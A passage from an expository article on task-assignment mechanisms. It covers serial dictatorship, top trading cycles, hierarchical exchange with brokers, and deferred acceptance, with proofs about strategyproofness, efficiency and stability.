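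This condition and strategyproofness together force a serial dictatorship. (If there are more tasks than agents, we must also require that no agent prefers an idle task to its own.) Suppose agent 1 is first in the order, but its favourite task goes to agent 2. If agent 2 copied agent 1's list, it would still get that task, which is on its menu and now tops its list. The two lists would then be identical, but agent 2 would have the better task despite coming later in the order, which violates the condition. So agent 1 always gets its favourite, and the same reasoning applies to the next agent in the order and the remaining tasks.

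This theorem assumes nothing about coalitions. It derives group strategyproofness from protection against individual lies and consistent treatment of identical lists. A manager can probably justify the second condition to the agents more easily than non-bossiness.

Coreno and Feng also study a weaker condition, under which the choice between two agents with identical lists may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the shared list. The rules that satisfy both this condition and group strategyproofness are exactly the sequential dictatorships. Replacing group strategyproofness with strategyproofness would admit other rules, such as the one that uses agent 1's second choice.

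Part of the proof shows why such a mechanism never leaves two agents wanting to swap. Suppose agent 1 has x and agent 2 has y, and each prefers the other's task. By Maskin monotonicity, they keep these tasks if both report x first and y second, and also if both report y first and x second. Agent 1 gets the shared first choice in the first case and agent 2 gets it in the second, so which agent does better depends on the list they share. The condition forbids this.

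Coreno and Feng read their theorems as impossibility results. A manager who wants a group strategyproof mechanism other than choosing in turn must sometimes favour one agent over another when both most want task x, but favour the other when both most want task y. This is hard to defend if the two agents have equal claims to every task, but natural if one has a better claim to x and the other to y.

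### What a fixed order costs

In a serial dictatorship, the agent in place $k$ always gets one of its $k$ favourite tasks, since at most $k-1$ of them can be gone. This guarantee is strong for agents near the front, but with ten agents and ten tasks, the last agent has no guarantee. Sequential dictatorships can be harsher. In an example from Coreno and Feng, agent 1 chooses first, and the others follow in ascending order if it takes one particular task and in descending order if it takes any other, so agent 1's choice determines whether agent 2 goes second or last.

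In a serial dictatorship, nobody prefers the task of someone later in the order to their own. Once the order is fixed, it is the only mechanism with this property that also never leaves an agent preferring an unassigned task to their own. Its fairness therefore depends entirely on the order. Waiting time may be a good basis for the order. Exam scores are more doubtful, as Coreno and Feng point out, because they partly reflect family wealth. A manager without a good basis can draw the order by lot, which at least gives everyone the same chances beforehand.

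A fixed order can also give fewer agents their first choice than another assignment would. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the tasks a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. The order 1, 2, 3 produces one first choice, one second choice and one third choice. Giving c to agent 2 and b to agent 3 would produce two first choices and one third.

Maximising the number of first choices, then second choices, and so on, again lets a single agent gain by lying. Coreno and Feng build such a rule, with a safeguard that gives each agent the same guarantee as its place in the order would. Suppose agents 1 and 3 truly rank the tasks a, b, c and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a. The rule gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3, so two agents get their first choice and one gets its third. If agent 3 falsely reports b, a, c, the rule can give it b and agent 2 c, so that two agents still get their reported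 first choice and the other now gets its second. The rule therefore gives agent 3 b, which it truly prefers to c.

Another remedy is to give the agents who chose late an early turn next time. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026), in *Who Picks First?*, study people who divide items such as season tickets by picking in rounds, and recommend reversing the order between rounds among people who get the same number of items. But they prove that once two or more people pick more than once, any fixed picking order that limits envy to a single item gives someone a reason to misreport in some situations. That person can pass over an item that is likely to still be there at their next turn. A manager who hands out a new set of tasks every week avoids this problem by alternating the order on a fixed schedule, because this week's picks then don't affect what anyone can choose from next week.

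The main advantage of choosing in turn is that agents can see for themselves why lying is pointless, without having to trust a proof. On its turn, an agent can take its favourite remaining task, and no other pick could lead to anything better. The economist Shengwu Li calls mechanisms with this feature *obviously strategyproof*. That transparency also matters for fairness, since the mechanism does not reward agents for being better at strategy or better connected.

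For interchangeable tasks and agents with a sensible queue, this simplicity probably outweighs the drawbacks. The case for choosing in turn is weaker when agents have claims to particular tasks, because a single order cannot reflect those claims. In the example, agent 1 has the highest priority for a, but under the order 3, 2, 1, agent 3 takes a and agent 1 gets c, its last choice.

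## Trading cycles: giving agents rights over tasks and letting them exchange

A manager can turn agents' priorities for tasks into ownership and let the agents trade, instead of fixing a picking order. In the three-agent example, each agent has the highest priority for a different task, so agent 1 can own a, agent 2 can own b and agent 3 can own c before they trade.

*Top trading cycles* is a procedure for organising these trades. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974 in a paper on markets for houses, and credited it to David Gale, one of the inventors of deferred acceptance. Every agent starts with one task and submits a ranking. Each round then has three steps:

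1. Each remaining agent points to the owner of its favourite remaining task, who may be the agent itself.
2. Wherever the arrows form a cycle, each agent in the cycle takes the task it pointed to.
3. Those agents leave with their tasks, and the others go on to the next round.

Every round has a cycle, because anyone who follows the arrows eventually returns to an agent they have already passed. At least one agent leaves in every round, so $n$ agents need at most $n$ rounds.

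With the true lists in the example, agent 1 points to agent 2, who owns b, while agents 2 and 3 both point to agent 1, who owns a. Agents 1 and 2 form a cycle and swap, so each gets its first choice. In the next round, agent 3 is alone and keeps c, its second choice. Agent 3 has higher priority than agent 2 for task a, but agent 2 gets it because agent 1 owned a and wanted b.

Roth (1982), in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, points out that the result is also a market outcome. Suppose all tasks that leave in the same round have the same price, and tasks that leave in earlier rounds cost more. Each agent then has the best task it could buy by selling its own. If a and b cost 2 and c costs 1, agent 3 cannot afford a.

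An agent can always point to itself, so it never ends up with a task it likes less than the one it owned (*individual rationality*). The assignment is also Pareto efficient, because agents who leave in the first round get their first choices, and those who leave later could only do better by taking a task from someone who left earlier. Shapley and Scarf proved the stronger property that the assignment is in the *core*, meaning no group could do better by withdrawing and redistributing the tasks its own members brought. Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1977 that, with strict rankings, it is the only assignment in the core.

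### Why joint lies fail

Suppose a coalition lies and no member ends up worse off. The proof compares the procedure's run under truthful reports with its run under the coalition's lies, and shows that every agent gets the same task in both.

In the honest run, every agent in a cycle that forms in the first round gets its first choice. In the dishonest run, when the first of these agents leaves, the others are still there, and so are their tasks. If the departing agent is truthful, it points to its first choice and gets it. If it belongs to the coalition, it also gets its first choice, because it is no worse off and its ranking has no ties. Either way, it takes the task of the next agent in the cycle, who must leave at the same time. The same reasoning applies to each agent around the cycle, so they all leave together with the tasks they got in the honest run.

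Now suppose this holds for everyone who leaves before round $t$ of the honest run, and take a cycle that forms in round $t$. Any task its agents prefer to their own went to an agent who left earlier. By assumption, the same agents take those tasks in the dishonest run, so nobody in the cycle can do better. When the first of them leaves, the task it got in the honest run is still available. A truthful agent therefore gets that task, and so does a coalition member, since the lie leaves no member worse off. The rest of the cycle leaves with it, as in the first round. By induction, the lie changes nobody's task, so no coalition member gains.

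Roth's proof, which concerns one agent at a time, relies on the fact that a chain of agents pointing to agent 1 stays in place until agent 1 leaves. If agent 2 points to agent 1, and agent 3 points to agent 2, neither can complete a trade without agent 1. Any trade open to agent 1 now will therefore still be open in later rounds, so agent 1 loses nothing by first trying for something better. The persistence of these chains also matters later for agents who own several tasks.

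Sources differ on who first proved the group result. Pycia and Ünver credit Roth, but his theorem shows only that each trader does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. *Coalition Strategy-Proofness and Monotonicity in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets* (Takamiya, 2000) credits Roth with the single-agent result and Charles Bird's 1984 paper with the group result. This attribution fits Roth's text better.

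Bird's proof contains a mistake, however, as Sandholtz and Tai (2024), in *Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods*, discovered. Bird claimed that an agent can gain only if someone in an earlier cycle moves up a task that honestly leaves in the gaining agent's cycle or later. In their counterexample, agents 1 to 4 own tasks a to d, and their rankings begin as follows:

| Agent | Owns | True ranking begins | Task if all are honest | Task if agent 2 puts a first |
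|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, a | b | b |
| 2 | b | c, b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a, d, c | a | d |
| 4 | d | c, d | d | c |

Agent 4 gains, although agent 2 only moved a task from its own cycle up its reported ranking. The theorem still holds because agent 2 ends up with a, which it likes less than the b it started with. Sandholtz and Tai corrected the claim to allow for tasks from the liar's own cycle and proved both the weak and the strong version. Bird had presented the strong version as an immediate corollary, but they found it less obvious.

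### Sharing the advantage evenly

Owning one task each removes the built-in advantage of going first. Long and Velez (2021), in *Balanced House Allocation*, call a mechanism *balanced* if every agent gets its first choice at the same number of profiles, its second choice at the same number, and so on. With three agents and three tasks, the counts over all 216 profiles are:

| Mechanism and agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
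|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in turn, agent 1 | 216 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing in turn, agent 2 | 144 | 72 | 0 |
| Choosing in turn, agent 3 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Top trading cycles, each agent | 144 | 48 | 24 |

Both mechanisms produce 432 first choices in total, but top trading cycles spreads them equally among the agents. Long and Velez prove that top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is balanced, efficient and group strategyproof, unless there are exactly three agents and three tasks. However, the count of first choices treats all rankings as equally likely. If everyone in an office wants the site visit, its owner has much the same advantage as the agent who picks first.

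### Inheriting tasks

When there are more tasks than agents, some agents may own several tasks and others none. Each owner leaves with only one task, so the manager needs a rule for who gets the rest. Pápai's 2000 paper introduced *hierarchical exchange*, in which agents trade in cycles as before and those who remain inherit the departing owners' other tasks.

Pycia and Ünver describe these mechanisms with a list of ownership rights. The list gives an owner for each remaining task, depending on which agents have already left with which tasks. The only requirement is that an agent who owns a task keeps owning it until the agent or the task leaves.

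Suppose there are six agents and seven tasks, with these rights:

| Tasks | First owner | Heirs, in order |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 4, 5, 6, 3, 2 |
| d, e | 2 | 5, 6, 4, 3, 1 if agent 2 left with a; otherwise 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| f, g | 3 | 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 |

Agent 1 ranks d first, and agent 2 ranks a first. Agent 3 ranks a first and b second, agent 4 ranks d first and e second, agent 5 ranks a first and f second, and agent 6 ranks b first and g second.

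In the first round, agents 1 and 2 swap, so agent 1 leaves with d and agent 2 with a. Agent 4 inherits b and c, and agent 5 inherits e. In the second round, agent 3 wants b from agent 4, who wants e from agent 5, who wants f from agent 3, so the three trade in a cycle. Agent 6 has owned nothing so far, so nobody has pointed to it and its list has made no difference. It now inherits c and g and takes g, leaving c unassigned.

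Agent 6 would have inherited e if agent 2 had left with any task other than a. But agent 2 can redirect e only by giving up a, its first choice. Sequential dictatorships are safe for the same reason. They are a special case of hierarchical exchange in which one agent at a time owns all the remaining tasks.

Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Supplement to “Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources”*, show that an agent can gain by misreporting when it can lose a task it owns before leaving. Suppose agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b and c, but b and c pass to agent 3 once agent 1 has left with a. All three agents prefer a to b and b to c. If they report honestly, agent 1 takes a, agent 3 then takes b, and agent 2 gets c. If agent 2 instead claims to like b best, it takes b in the first round, before b passes to agent 3.

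Because ownership lasts, the set of tasks an agent could obtain never shrinks from round to round, so the agent has no reason to take its second choice early. An agent's list also affects nobody else unless it changes the agent's own task, because any two lists that get the agent the same task produce the same cycles, though perhaps in different rounds. Every hierarchical exchange mechanism is Pareto efficient, and Pápai used the lemma on non-bossiness to show that each is also group strategyproof. She proved that they are the only mechanisms with both properties that are also reallocation-proof, a condition that rules out certain gains by pairs who misreport and then swap the tasks they receive.

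### Brokers

Some mechanisms are group strategyproof and efficient but fail that extra condition. Pápai gave an example, and Pycia and Ünver found a description that covers all of them. It adds a weaker right than ownership. A *broker* controls a task and can trade it for another, but cannot take it while another agent wants it.

Let agent 1 be the broker of a, while agent 2 owns b and agent 3 owns c. The agents trade in cycles, except that agent 1 may not point to a as long as anyone else remains. Suppose all three rank a first, and agents 2 and 3 both rank b second. The result depends on agent 1's second choice:

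| Agent 1's ranking | Trade | Tasks of agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 and 2 swap | b, a, c |
| a, c, b | 1 and 3 swap | c, b, a |

In hierarchical exchange, a would have an owner, who would get it in both cases. Here agent 1 decides who gets a, as Ruth decided which of two juniors got the site visit. Unlike Ruth, agent 1 can favour someone only by changing its own task, so the mechanism is non-bossy. Agent 1 cannot get a by lying, because it gets a only if the other two both prefer to take other tasks, and its list does not affect their preferences. The assignment is efficient because the broker misses its first choice only when another agent ranks that task first.

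The assignments a mechanism produces are enough to show whether a task has an owner or a broker. A task has an owner if one particular agent gets it whenever that agent ranks it first. It has a broker if one particular agent gets their second choice whenever everyone ranks that task first. Pycia and Ünver prove that in every group strategyproof and efficient mechanism, each task has either a single owner or a single broker, at the start and after any departures. They call this result the keystone of their paper, and its proof is the hardest.

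*Trading cycles* is their name for the resulting procedure. When tasks outnumber agents, the rights must satisfy these conditions:

- At most one task has a broker at any time, and the broker controls nothing else.
- An owner keeps a task until one of them leaves.
- A broker keeps that role as long as at least two of the current owners remain. If only one remains, the broker may lose the task to that owner.
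- If an agent leaves with a task that someone else controlled, that person becomes the owner of whatever the departing agent owned.
- The last remaining agent owns everything that is left.

The conditions on brokers prevent early grabbing, as lasting ownership does. Suppose agent 2 is the broker of b, and agents 1, 3 and 4 own a, c and d. Agents 1 and 2 rank a first, agents 3 and 4 rank b first, and agents 2 and 3 both rank c second. Agent 1 leaves with a. If b now passed to agent 4, agent 4 would take it, agent 3 would keep c, and agent 2 would be left with d. Agent 2 could have done better by claiming to want c most and trading b for c in the first round. To remove this incentive to lie, agent 2 must stay the broker while agents 3 and 4 both remain.

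The main theorem is that a mechanism is group strategyproof and Pareto efficient if and only if it is a trading-cycles mechanism. Top trading cycles, hierarchical exchange and having agents choose in turn are special cases. A manager who wants both properties therefore only has to decide which rights to give the agents.

The theorem assumes that each agent receives exactly one task and ranks the tasks without ties. Lars Ehlers showed in 2002 that if agents may be indifferent between any tasks, no mechanism is both group strategyproof and Pareto efficient. The main proof also assumes more tasks than agents. The supplement drops this assumption, which introduces one exception: when exactly three agents and three tasks remain, all three tasks may have brokers. Drafts of the paper before 2015 wrongly ruled this out, and Sophie Bade noticed the mistake.

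According to Long and Velez, a mechanism with three brokers chooses an efficient assignment in which as few agents as possible do the task they broker, with a special rule for ties. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 broker a, b and c in the running example. Of the three efficient assignments, one gives c to agent 3 and another gives b to agent 2. The mechanism chooses the third, which gives b to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3, because nobody does the task they broker. Agent 2 gets its last choice, whereas top trading cycles gave it its first.

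Pycia and Ünver suggest that brokers could help a manager who wants to keep a less proficient employee off a particular task whenever an efficient assignment allows it. Under hierarchical exchange, this employee would have to own nothing until that task or all the other employees had been assigned. As the task's broker, the employee can trade it from the start. If agent 1 is bad at task a and brokers it, and everyone ranks the tasks a, b, c, then agent 1 gets its second choice, b, and agent 2 gets a.

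But brokerage does not always achieve the manager's aim. Suppose agent 3 ranks c first, while agents 1 and 2 both rank the tasks b, a, c. Agents 2 and 3 keep the tasks they own, and agent 1 is left with a. Giving b to agent 1 and a to agent 2 would also have been efficient. Brokerage is probably most useful when the sensitive task is popular, because the broker can then easily trade it away. Brokerage is also harder to explain to employees than ownership.

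### When every agent already owns a task

Workers often already have tasks and only want to exchange them. A mechanism should then be individually rational, or some workers would refuse to take part. Pycia and Ünver show that if every agent owns at least one task from the start, the individually rational, group strategyproof and efficient mechanisms are exactly the hierarchical exchange mechanisms that respect this ownership. These mechanisms have no brokers, because every remaining agent owns something and a broker cannot own anything.

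Ma (1994) proved in *Strategy-proofness and the strict core in a market with indivisibilities* that when each agent starts with one task, top trading cycles is the only individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategyproof mechanism. The theorem does not assume group strategyproofness, but top trading cycles has it, so a manager who wants only honest individual reports, efficiency and voluntary participation also gets protection against joint misreporting.

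A short proof uses an idea from Jay Sethuraman. Suppose a mechanism $f$ is strategyproof and individually rational but differs from top trading cycles at some profile. Pick an agent who gets different tasks from the two mechanisms, and let $x$ be the one it prefers. Change the agent's list so that $x$ is first and its own task is second. The mechanism that gave it $x$ still does. The other mechanism cannot give it $x$, because the agent would then have gained by submitting this list in place of its original one, so by individual rationality the agent gets its own task. The two mechanisms still disagree, so we can repeat this step with other agents until everyone who gets different tasks has its first choice under one mechanism and its own task under the other.

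Suppose some agents do better under $f$. Under $f$, their tasks can only go to one another. Agents who get the same task under both mechanisms cannot receive them, because the owners keep them under top trading cycles, and agents who do better under top trading cycles keep their own tasks under $f$. The agents who do better under $f$ therefore trade in cycles in which everyone gets their first choice. But top trading cycles carries out every such cycle in the first round, so these agents cannot do worse there, and no agent does better under $f$. By the same reasoning, the agents who do better under top trading cycles trade among themselves under that mechanism. Under $f$, they all keep their own tasks although they would all gain by trading, so $f$ is not efficient.

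Takamiya replaced efficiency with a weaker requirement, that the mechanism can produce every assignment at some profile. Together with group strategyproofness, this implies efficiency, so by Ma's theorem top trading cycles is the only group strategyproof and individually rational mechanism that can produce every assignment. Without Takamiya's requirement, a manager could satisfy the other two conditions by always leaving everyone with their own task.

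The short proof uses efficiency only in its last step, and later work has looked for the weakest condition that could replace it. In 2024, Özgün Ekici showed that *pair efficiency* is enough, meaning that no two agents want to swap the tasks they have received. In *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, Ekici and Yenmez (2026) instead use *pair rationality*, meaning that no two agents could swap their original tasks and leave one better off than under the mechanism and the other no worse off. They prove that top trading cycles is the only strategyproof mechanism that satisfies individual rationality and pair rationality.

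The three-agent case shows how a condition on pairs can force a three-way trade. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c and rank them b, a, c; c, b, a; and a, c, b. They could all get their first choices by trading in a circle, but suppose the mechanism leaves everyone with their own task. Now let the agents move their own task to the bottom of their lists, one after another:

| Change | Tasks of agents 1, 2 and 3 |
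|---|---|
| All lists as above | a, b, c |
| Agent 1 now reports b, c, a | c, b, a |
| Agent 2 now reports c, a, b | b, a, c |
| Agent 3 now reports a, b, c | c, a, b |

In the second row, agent 1 cannot get b, because it could then have gained by reporting this list earlier. It could get c by ranking c first, since agent 3 ranks a first and pair rationality would make them swap, so strategyproofness requires that it get c. Agent 2 cannot have c and so keeps b, which leaves a for agent 3. The next two rows follow in the same way. In the last row, agents 1 and 3 could swap their own tasks, which would leave agent 1 with c and give agent 3 its first choice, a, instead of b. This violates pair rationality, so the mechanism must carry out the three-way trade at the original profile. The proof for longer cycles similarly relies on shorter ones.

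Ekici and Yenmez's main theorem needs even less than this. Top trading cycles is the only strategyproof mechanism that satisfies three conditions:

- An agent who ranks its own task first keeps it.
- Two agents who each rank the other's task first swap.
- If one agent ranks another's task second, and that other agent ranks the first agent's task first, then either the first agent gets its first choice or the two swap.

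For a strategyproof mechanism, the first of these conditions implies individual rationality, since an agent who got something worse than its own task could gain by ranking its own task first. At a single profile, though, the conditions look much weaker than the ones they replace. With five agents, there is a profile at which all 120 assignments satisfy the first condition but only two are individually rational.

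### Limits on the length of cycles

Top trading cycles may need a cycle that includes every agent, and long cycles can be impractical. In kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors trade donors, hospitals want to carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time. A manager might likewise allow only two-way swaps, to avoid a chain of handovers that fails if one person falls ill.

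Ekici and Yenmez's theorem implies that if a cap prevents cycles from including all the agents, no strategyproof mechanism satisfies the three conditions. Any such mechanism would have to be top trading cycles, which carries out a cycle longer than the cap at some preference profiles. Giving up efficiency does not help, because the theorem does not assume it.

With three agents and only two-way swaps, the conflict arises even if everyone is honest. In the last row of the table, agent 1 ranks b, c, a, agent 2 ranks c, a, b and agent 3 ranks a, b, c. Suppose agents 1 and 3 swap, so agent 1 gets c, agent 3 gets a and agent 2 is left with b, its last choice. Agents 1 and 2 would then both prefer to exchange the tasks they started with. The same problem arises whichever pair swaps, and if nobody swaps, every pair would prefer to.

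A manager who caps the length of cycles must therefore give up either strategyproofness or some of the guarantees to individuals and pairs. Giving up the guarantees to pairs is probably better. For example, a manager can let everyone keep their task, or fix pairs in advance and let each pair swap only if both members prefer it. Neither individuals nor coalitions can gain by lying under either rule, but many useful trades never happen.

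The impossibility depends on strict rankings. In kidney exchange, doctors sometimes treat all compatible kidneys as equally good, so a patient reports only which ones are compatible. In 2005, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver constructed strategyproof mechanisms for that case that use only two-way exchanges and are efficient among the assignments such exchanges allow.

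## Deferred acceptance when tasks have priorities

Under top trading cycles, agent 1 traded a to agent 2, although agent 3 had higher priority for a than agent 2. This is reasonable if priorities are a kind of property that agents may trade. It is harder to defend if priorities reflect who needs a task most or who does it best, because agent 3 could complain that the manager ignored its higher priority.

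An assignment is *stable* if no agent has such a complaint, meaning that no agent prefers another task to its own when that task is idle or belongs to someone with lower priority for it. *Deferred acceptance* always produces a stable assignment. It comes from a 1962 paper that the *American Mathematical Monthly* reprinted as Gale and Shapley (2013), *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Each round has two steps:

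1. Every agent without a task applies for the highest task on its list from which the manager has not yet rejected it.
2. For each task, the manager compares the new applicants with the agent who holds it, if there is one. The one with the highest priority holds the task for now, and the manager rejects the others.

The rounds end when every agent holds a task, and only then do the assignments become final. With the true lists in the running example, this takes four rounds:

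| Round | Applications | Holder of a | Holder of b | Holder of c | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for b, 2 and 3 for a | 3 | 1 | nobody | 2 |
| 2 | 2 for b | 3 | 2 | nobody | 1 |
| 3 | 1 for a | 1 | 2 | nobody | 3 |
| 4 | 3 for c | 1 | 2 | 3 | nobody |

Every agent gets its second choice. The result is stable because any agent who prefers another task has already applied for it and lost to someone with higher priority, and a task only passes to agents with higher priority than its current holder.

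No agent would do better in any other stable assignment. Suppose, for contradiction, that the manager rejects agent 2 from a task that it gets in some stable assignment, and that this is the first such rejection. The manager preferred another applicant, say agent 3, who has a different task in that stable assignment. Agent 3 has not yet been rejected from any task it could have in a stable assignment, so it ranks the task it is applying for above that different one. Agent 3 would then have a complaint against the stable assignment, because it prefers agent 2's task and the manager prefers it to agent 2 for that task. This is a contradiction.

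However, stability can conflict with efficiency. All three efficient assignments in the example are unstable. If agents 1, 2 and 3 get b, a and c respectively, agent 3 has a complaint about a. If they get b, c and a, agent 2 has a complaint about b. If they get c, b and a, agent 1 has a complaint about a. The inefficient assignment is the only stable one.

### A favour that costs nothing

Suppose agent 3 reports c, a, b instead of a, c, b. The three agents apply for three different tasks, and the procedure ends after one round. Agent 3 still gets c, but agents 1 and 2 now get their first choices, b and a respectively.

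Agent 3 could not have kept a, but its application set off a chain of rejections. It displaced agent 2, who then applied to b and displaced agent 1, who then applied to a and displaced agent 3. If agent 3 does not apply to a, agent 1 keeps b and agent 2 keeps a. Deferred acceptance is therefore bossy and not group strategyproof.

Dubins and Freedman (*Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, 1981) originally expected that if one liar in a coalition did better, another would have to do worse. David Gale showed them a counterexample. The running example is that counterexample with the names changed.

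### Why the liars cannot all gain

Dubins and Freedman proved that deferred acceptance is weakly group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition of agents can lie in a way that gives every member a better task.

The theorem is easiest to see when the coalition includes every agent and there are as many tasks as agents. Under truthful reporting, the procedure ends when the last task receives its first application. Only one agent applies for that task, so every other agent prefers their own task to it. Any assignment must give that task to someone, and that agent is no better off than if everyone had reported truthfully.

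For smaller coalitions, a short proof uses a lemma that J. S. Hwang formulated and Gale and Marilda Sotomayor proved in 1985. The lemma is that if any assignment makes some agents better off than deferred acceptance does with the true lists, then some agent who does not gain has a complaint about a task that one of the gainers received.

The theorem follows by contradiction. If every liar gained, the agent with the complaint would have to be honest, so its complaint would also hold under the reported lists. But deferred acceptance produced the assignment from those lists, so no agent can have a complaint under them.

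To prove the lemma, suppose first that a gainer receives a task that belonged to an agent who does not gain. That agent prefers the task it lost to its new one. It also has higher priority for the lost task than the gainer, since otherwise the gainer would have had a complaint against the original assignment. So it has the required complaint against the new assignment.

The remaining possibility is that the gainers only exchange tasks among themselves. In the honest run, each of them applied for the task it would receive under the misreport, and the manager rejected it. Consider the last application that any gainer made in the honest run, and call the task x. The manager had already rejected a gainer from x, so another agent was holding x and lost it to this application. This agent is not a gainer, because a gainer would have had to apply again after losing x. It prefers x to the task it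 ended up with. It also has higher priority for x than the gainer who would receive x under the misreport, because whoever holds a task outranks everyone the manager rejected from it earlier.

In the running example, agents 1 and 2 gain, and the last application either makes is agent 1's application for a. Agent 3 was holding a at that point, so it has the complaint. Agent 3 hides the complaint by lying, because it no longer claims to want a. The proof fails when a liar neither gains nor loses, since that liar may be the agent with the complaint.

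Dubins and Freedman's proof counts applications instead. The order in which agents apply does not affect the result, so they let the honest agents settle first and then admit the liars. If the liars make more applications, they cause more rejections, and every application that occurred before still occurs. Suppose all the liars gained. After removing their applications to tasks they like less than the ones they end up with, every application they make is one they also make when honest. Every task receives an application in the lying run, so every task must also receive one in the honest run before the last liar applies to the task it gets when honest. But the run ends once every task has an application, so that liar could never apply to that task, which is a contradiction.

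### What a successful coalition looks like

The strong version fails only when the honest assignment is inefficient. If a joint lie leaves no liar worse off and makes some agents better off, no gainer can have taken the task of an agent who does not gain. That agent would be worse off and therefore honest, and it would have a complaint under the reported lists. So the gainers only exchange tasks among themselves, and a beneficial exchange was still possible under the honest assignment. Conversely, if some agents prefer another assignment and nobody likes it less, all the agents can obtain it if each lists its new task first.

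A manager who finds such an exchange in the reported lists therefore knows that the agents have missed a chance to collude. Finding no exchange does not show that the agents reported truthfully, because after agent 3's lie all three appear to have their first choices.

Huang's *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* describes how a smaller coalition can do the same. The *cabal* is a circle of agents who each prefer the next one's task. The *accomplices* are the agents whose applications would disrupt the exchange, so each of them moves the tasks it would have applied for in the exchange below the task it gets anyway. In one example with five agents, two accomplices who gain nothing themselves change their lists so that two others get their first choices instead of their third.

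Huang proves that drawing lots among several such schemes cannot give every accomplice a chance to join the cabal and benefit, because every coalition needs at least one accomplice who belongs to no possible cabal at that profile. Other random schemes let every liar gain on average, but each liar then also risks a worse task.

Huang's accomplices hurt no other agent, because they only give up applications that would have failed. But contrary to his broader claim, a joint lie can help some agents at the expense of honest ones without leaving any liar worse off. If agent 3 truly ranks c first, honest lists give everyone their first choice. By reporting a, c, b, agent 3 pushes agents 1 and 2 down to their second choices and still gets c. With more agents and tasks, one false list can help one pair of agents as Huang's accomplices do and harm another pair in this way.

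How much a manager should worry about such favours depends on the purpose of the priorities. If the priorities protect the agents' claims, agent 3 has merely waived a claim that was useless to it, and its colleagues are better off. If they reflect skill, the lie gives task a to the least suitable agent instead of the most suitable. Dubins and Freedman remark that in their example, where universities rank students, the students do better and the universities do worse.

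### Priorities without cycles

Deferred acceptance resists coalitions under some priorities and not under others. Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, found the dividing line. Write $i \succ_x j$ if agent $i$ has higher priority than agent $j$ for task $x$. When there is one of each task, the priorities contain a *cycle* if there are two tasks $x$ and $y$ and three agents $i$, $j$ and $k$ such that

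$$i \succ_x j \succ_x k \quad \text{and} \quad k \succ_y i.$$

In the running example, the priority order for a is 1, 3, 2, and agent 2 comes before agent 1 for b. This is a cycle with $i = 1$, $j = 3$, $k = 2$, $x = a$ and $y = b$. Agents 1 and 2 each have priority over the other for the task the other wants, and agent 3 ranks between them for a.

Any cycle can cause the same problem. Suppose $i$ ranks $y$ first and $x$ second, $k$ ranks $x$ first and $y$ second, and $j$ ranks $x$ first and some third task second. If the remaining agents all want other tasks, the rounds go as in the table above. Agent $j$ ends up with its second choice, and $i$ and $k$ would like to swap.

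If priorities have no cycles, two agents with anyone between them in one task's order must be ranked the same way relative to each other for every task. So two agents can swap places between tasks only if they are neighbours in every order, and each agent can swap with at most one other. Acyclic priorities therefore form a single queue in which some neighbours are paired, and the order within each pair may depend on the task.

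Deferred acceptance then works like choosing in turn, except that a pair chooses together. If the two want different tasks, both get them. If they want the same task, the one with priority for it gets it, and the other takes its next choice. Suppose the priority order is 1, 3, 2 for tasks a and c, and 3, 1, 2 for task b. When all three agents report their true lists, agent 1 gets b and agent 3 gets a, their first choices, and agent 2 gets c.

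An agent's list affects its partner and the later agents only through the tasks that the pair takes, so the mechanism is non-bossy. It is also efficient, because the agents could have reached the same result by choosing one at a time in some order.

Ergin proved that deferred acceptance is efficient if and only if it is group strategyproof, and that both are equivalent to the priorities being acyclic. A fourth equivalent property is *consistency*, which means that if some agents leave with their tasks and the manager reruns the procedure for the rest, the remaining agents get the same tasks as before. The running example also violates consistency, because if agent 3 leaves with c and the manager reruns the procedure for the other two, they get b and a instead of a and b. In *Comment on "Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities"*, Narita (2021) found two errors in Ergin's proof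 and gave a new proof, so the theorem still holds.

If a task has several identical places, a cycle matters only when enough other agents can compete for the remaining places. Priorities may also be more complicated than a ranking. For a task with two places, a manager might want at least one experienced agent and otherwise follow seniority. *Axioms for Deferred Acceptance* (Kojima and Manea, 2010) covers such rules if they satisfy two conditions. The manager must fill as many places as the applicants allow, and must still choose an agent they had chosen if other applicants withdraw.

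They prove that in this setting efficiency, Maskin monotonicity and group strategyproofness are equivalent for deferred acceptance. In *On the Consistency of Deferred Acceptance when Priorities are Acceptant Substitutable*, Klijn (2011) added consistency to these equivalent properties. Taro Kumano defined the corresponding notion of a cycle in 2009.

Kojima and Manea also show that deferred acceptance satisfies a weaker form of Maskin monotonicity even when the priorities contain cycles. Moving c to the top of agent 3's list is a monotonic transformation, so a Maskin monotonic mechanism could not change the assignment. Deferred acceptance does change it, but only to one that every agent likes at least as much by the new lists. Kojima and Manea call this property *weak Maskin monotonicity*. They show that this property and two other requirements together characterise deferred acceptance: no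 agent prefers an idle task to its own, and no agent becomes worse off when others leave.

*On two competing mechanisms for priority-based allocation problems* (2004) shows that deferred acceptance and top trading cycles always give the same assignment if and only if the priorities are acyclic. Its definition of acyclic agrees with Ergin's when there is one of each task. If the priorities have cycles, a manager has to choose between respecting every priority and letting agents make every beneficial trade.

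Acyclicity is a severe restriction in practice. Priorities based on seniority usually satisfy it, because they rank everyone in the same order for every task. Priorities based on skill probably violate it in most workplaces, since the best electrician rarely also ranks near the top for translation. The condition must be even stricter when agents are uncertain about one another's lists.

### How stable mechanisms compare

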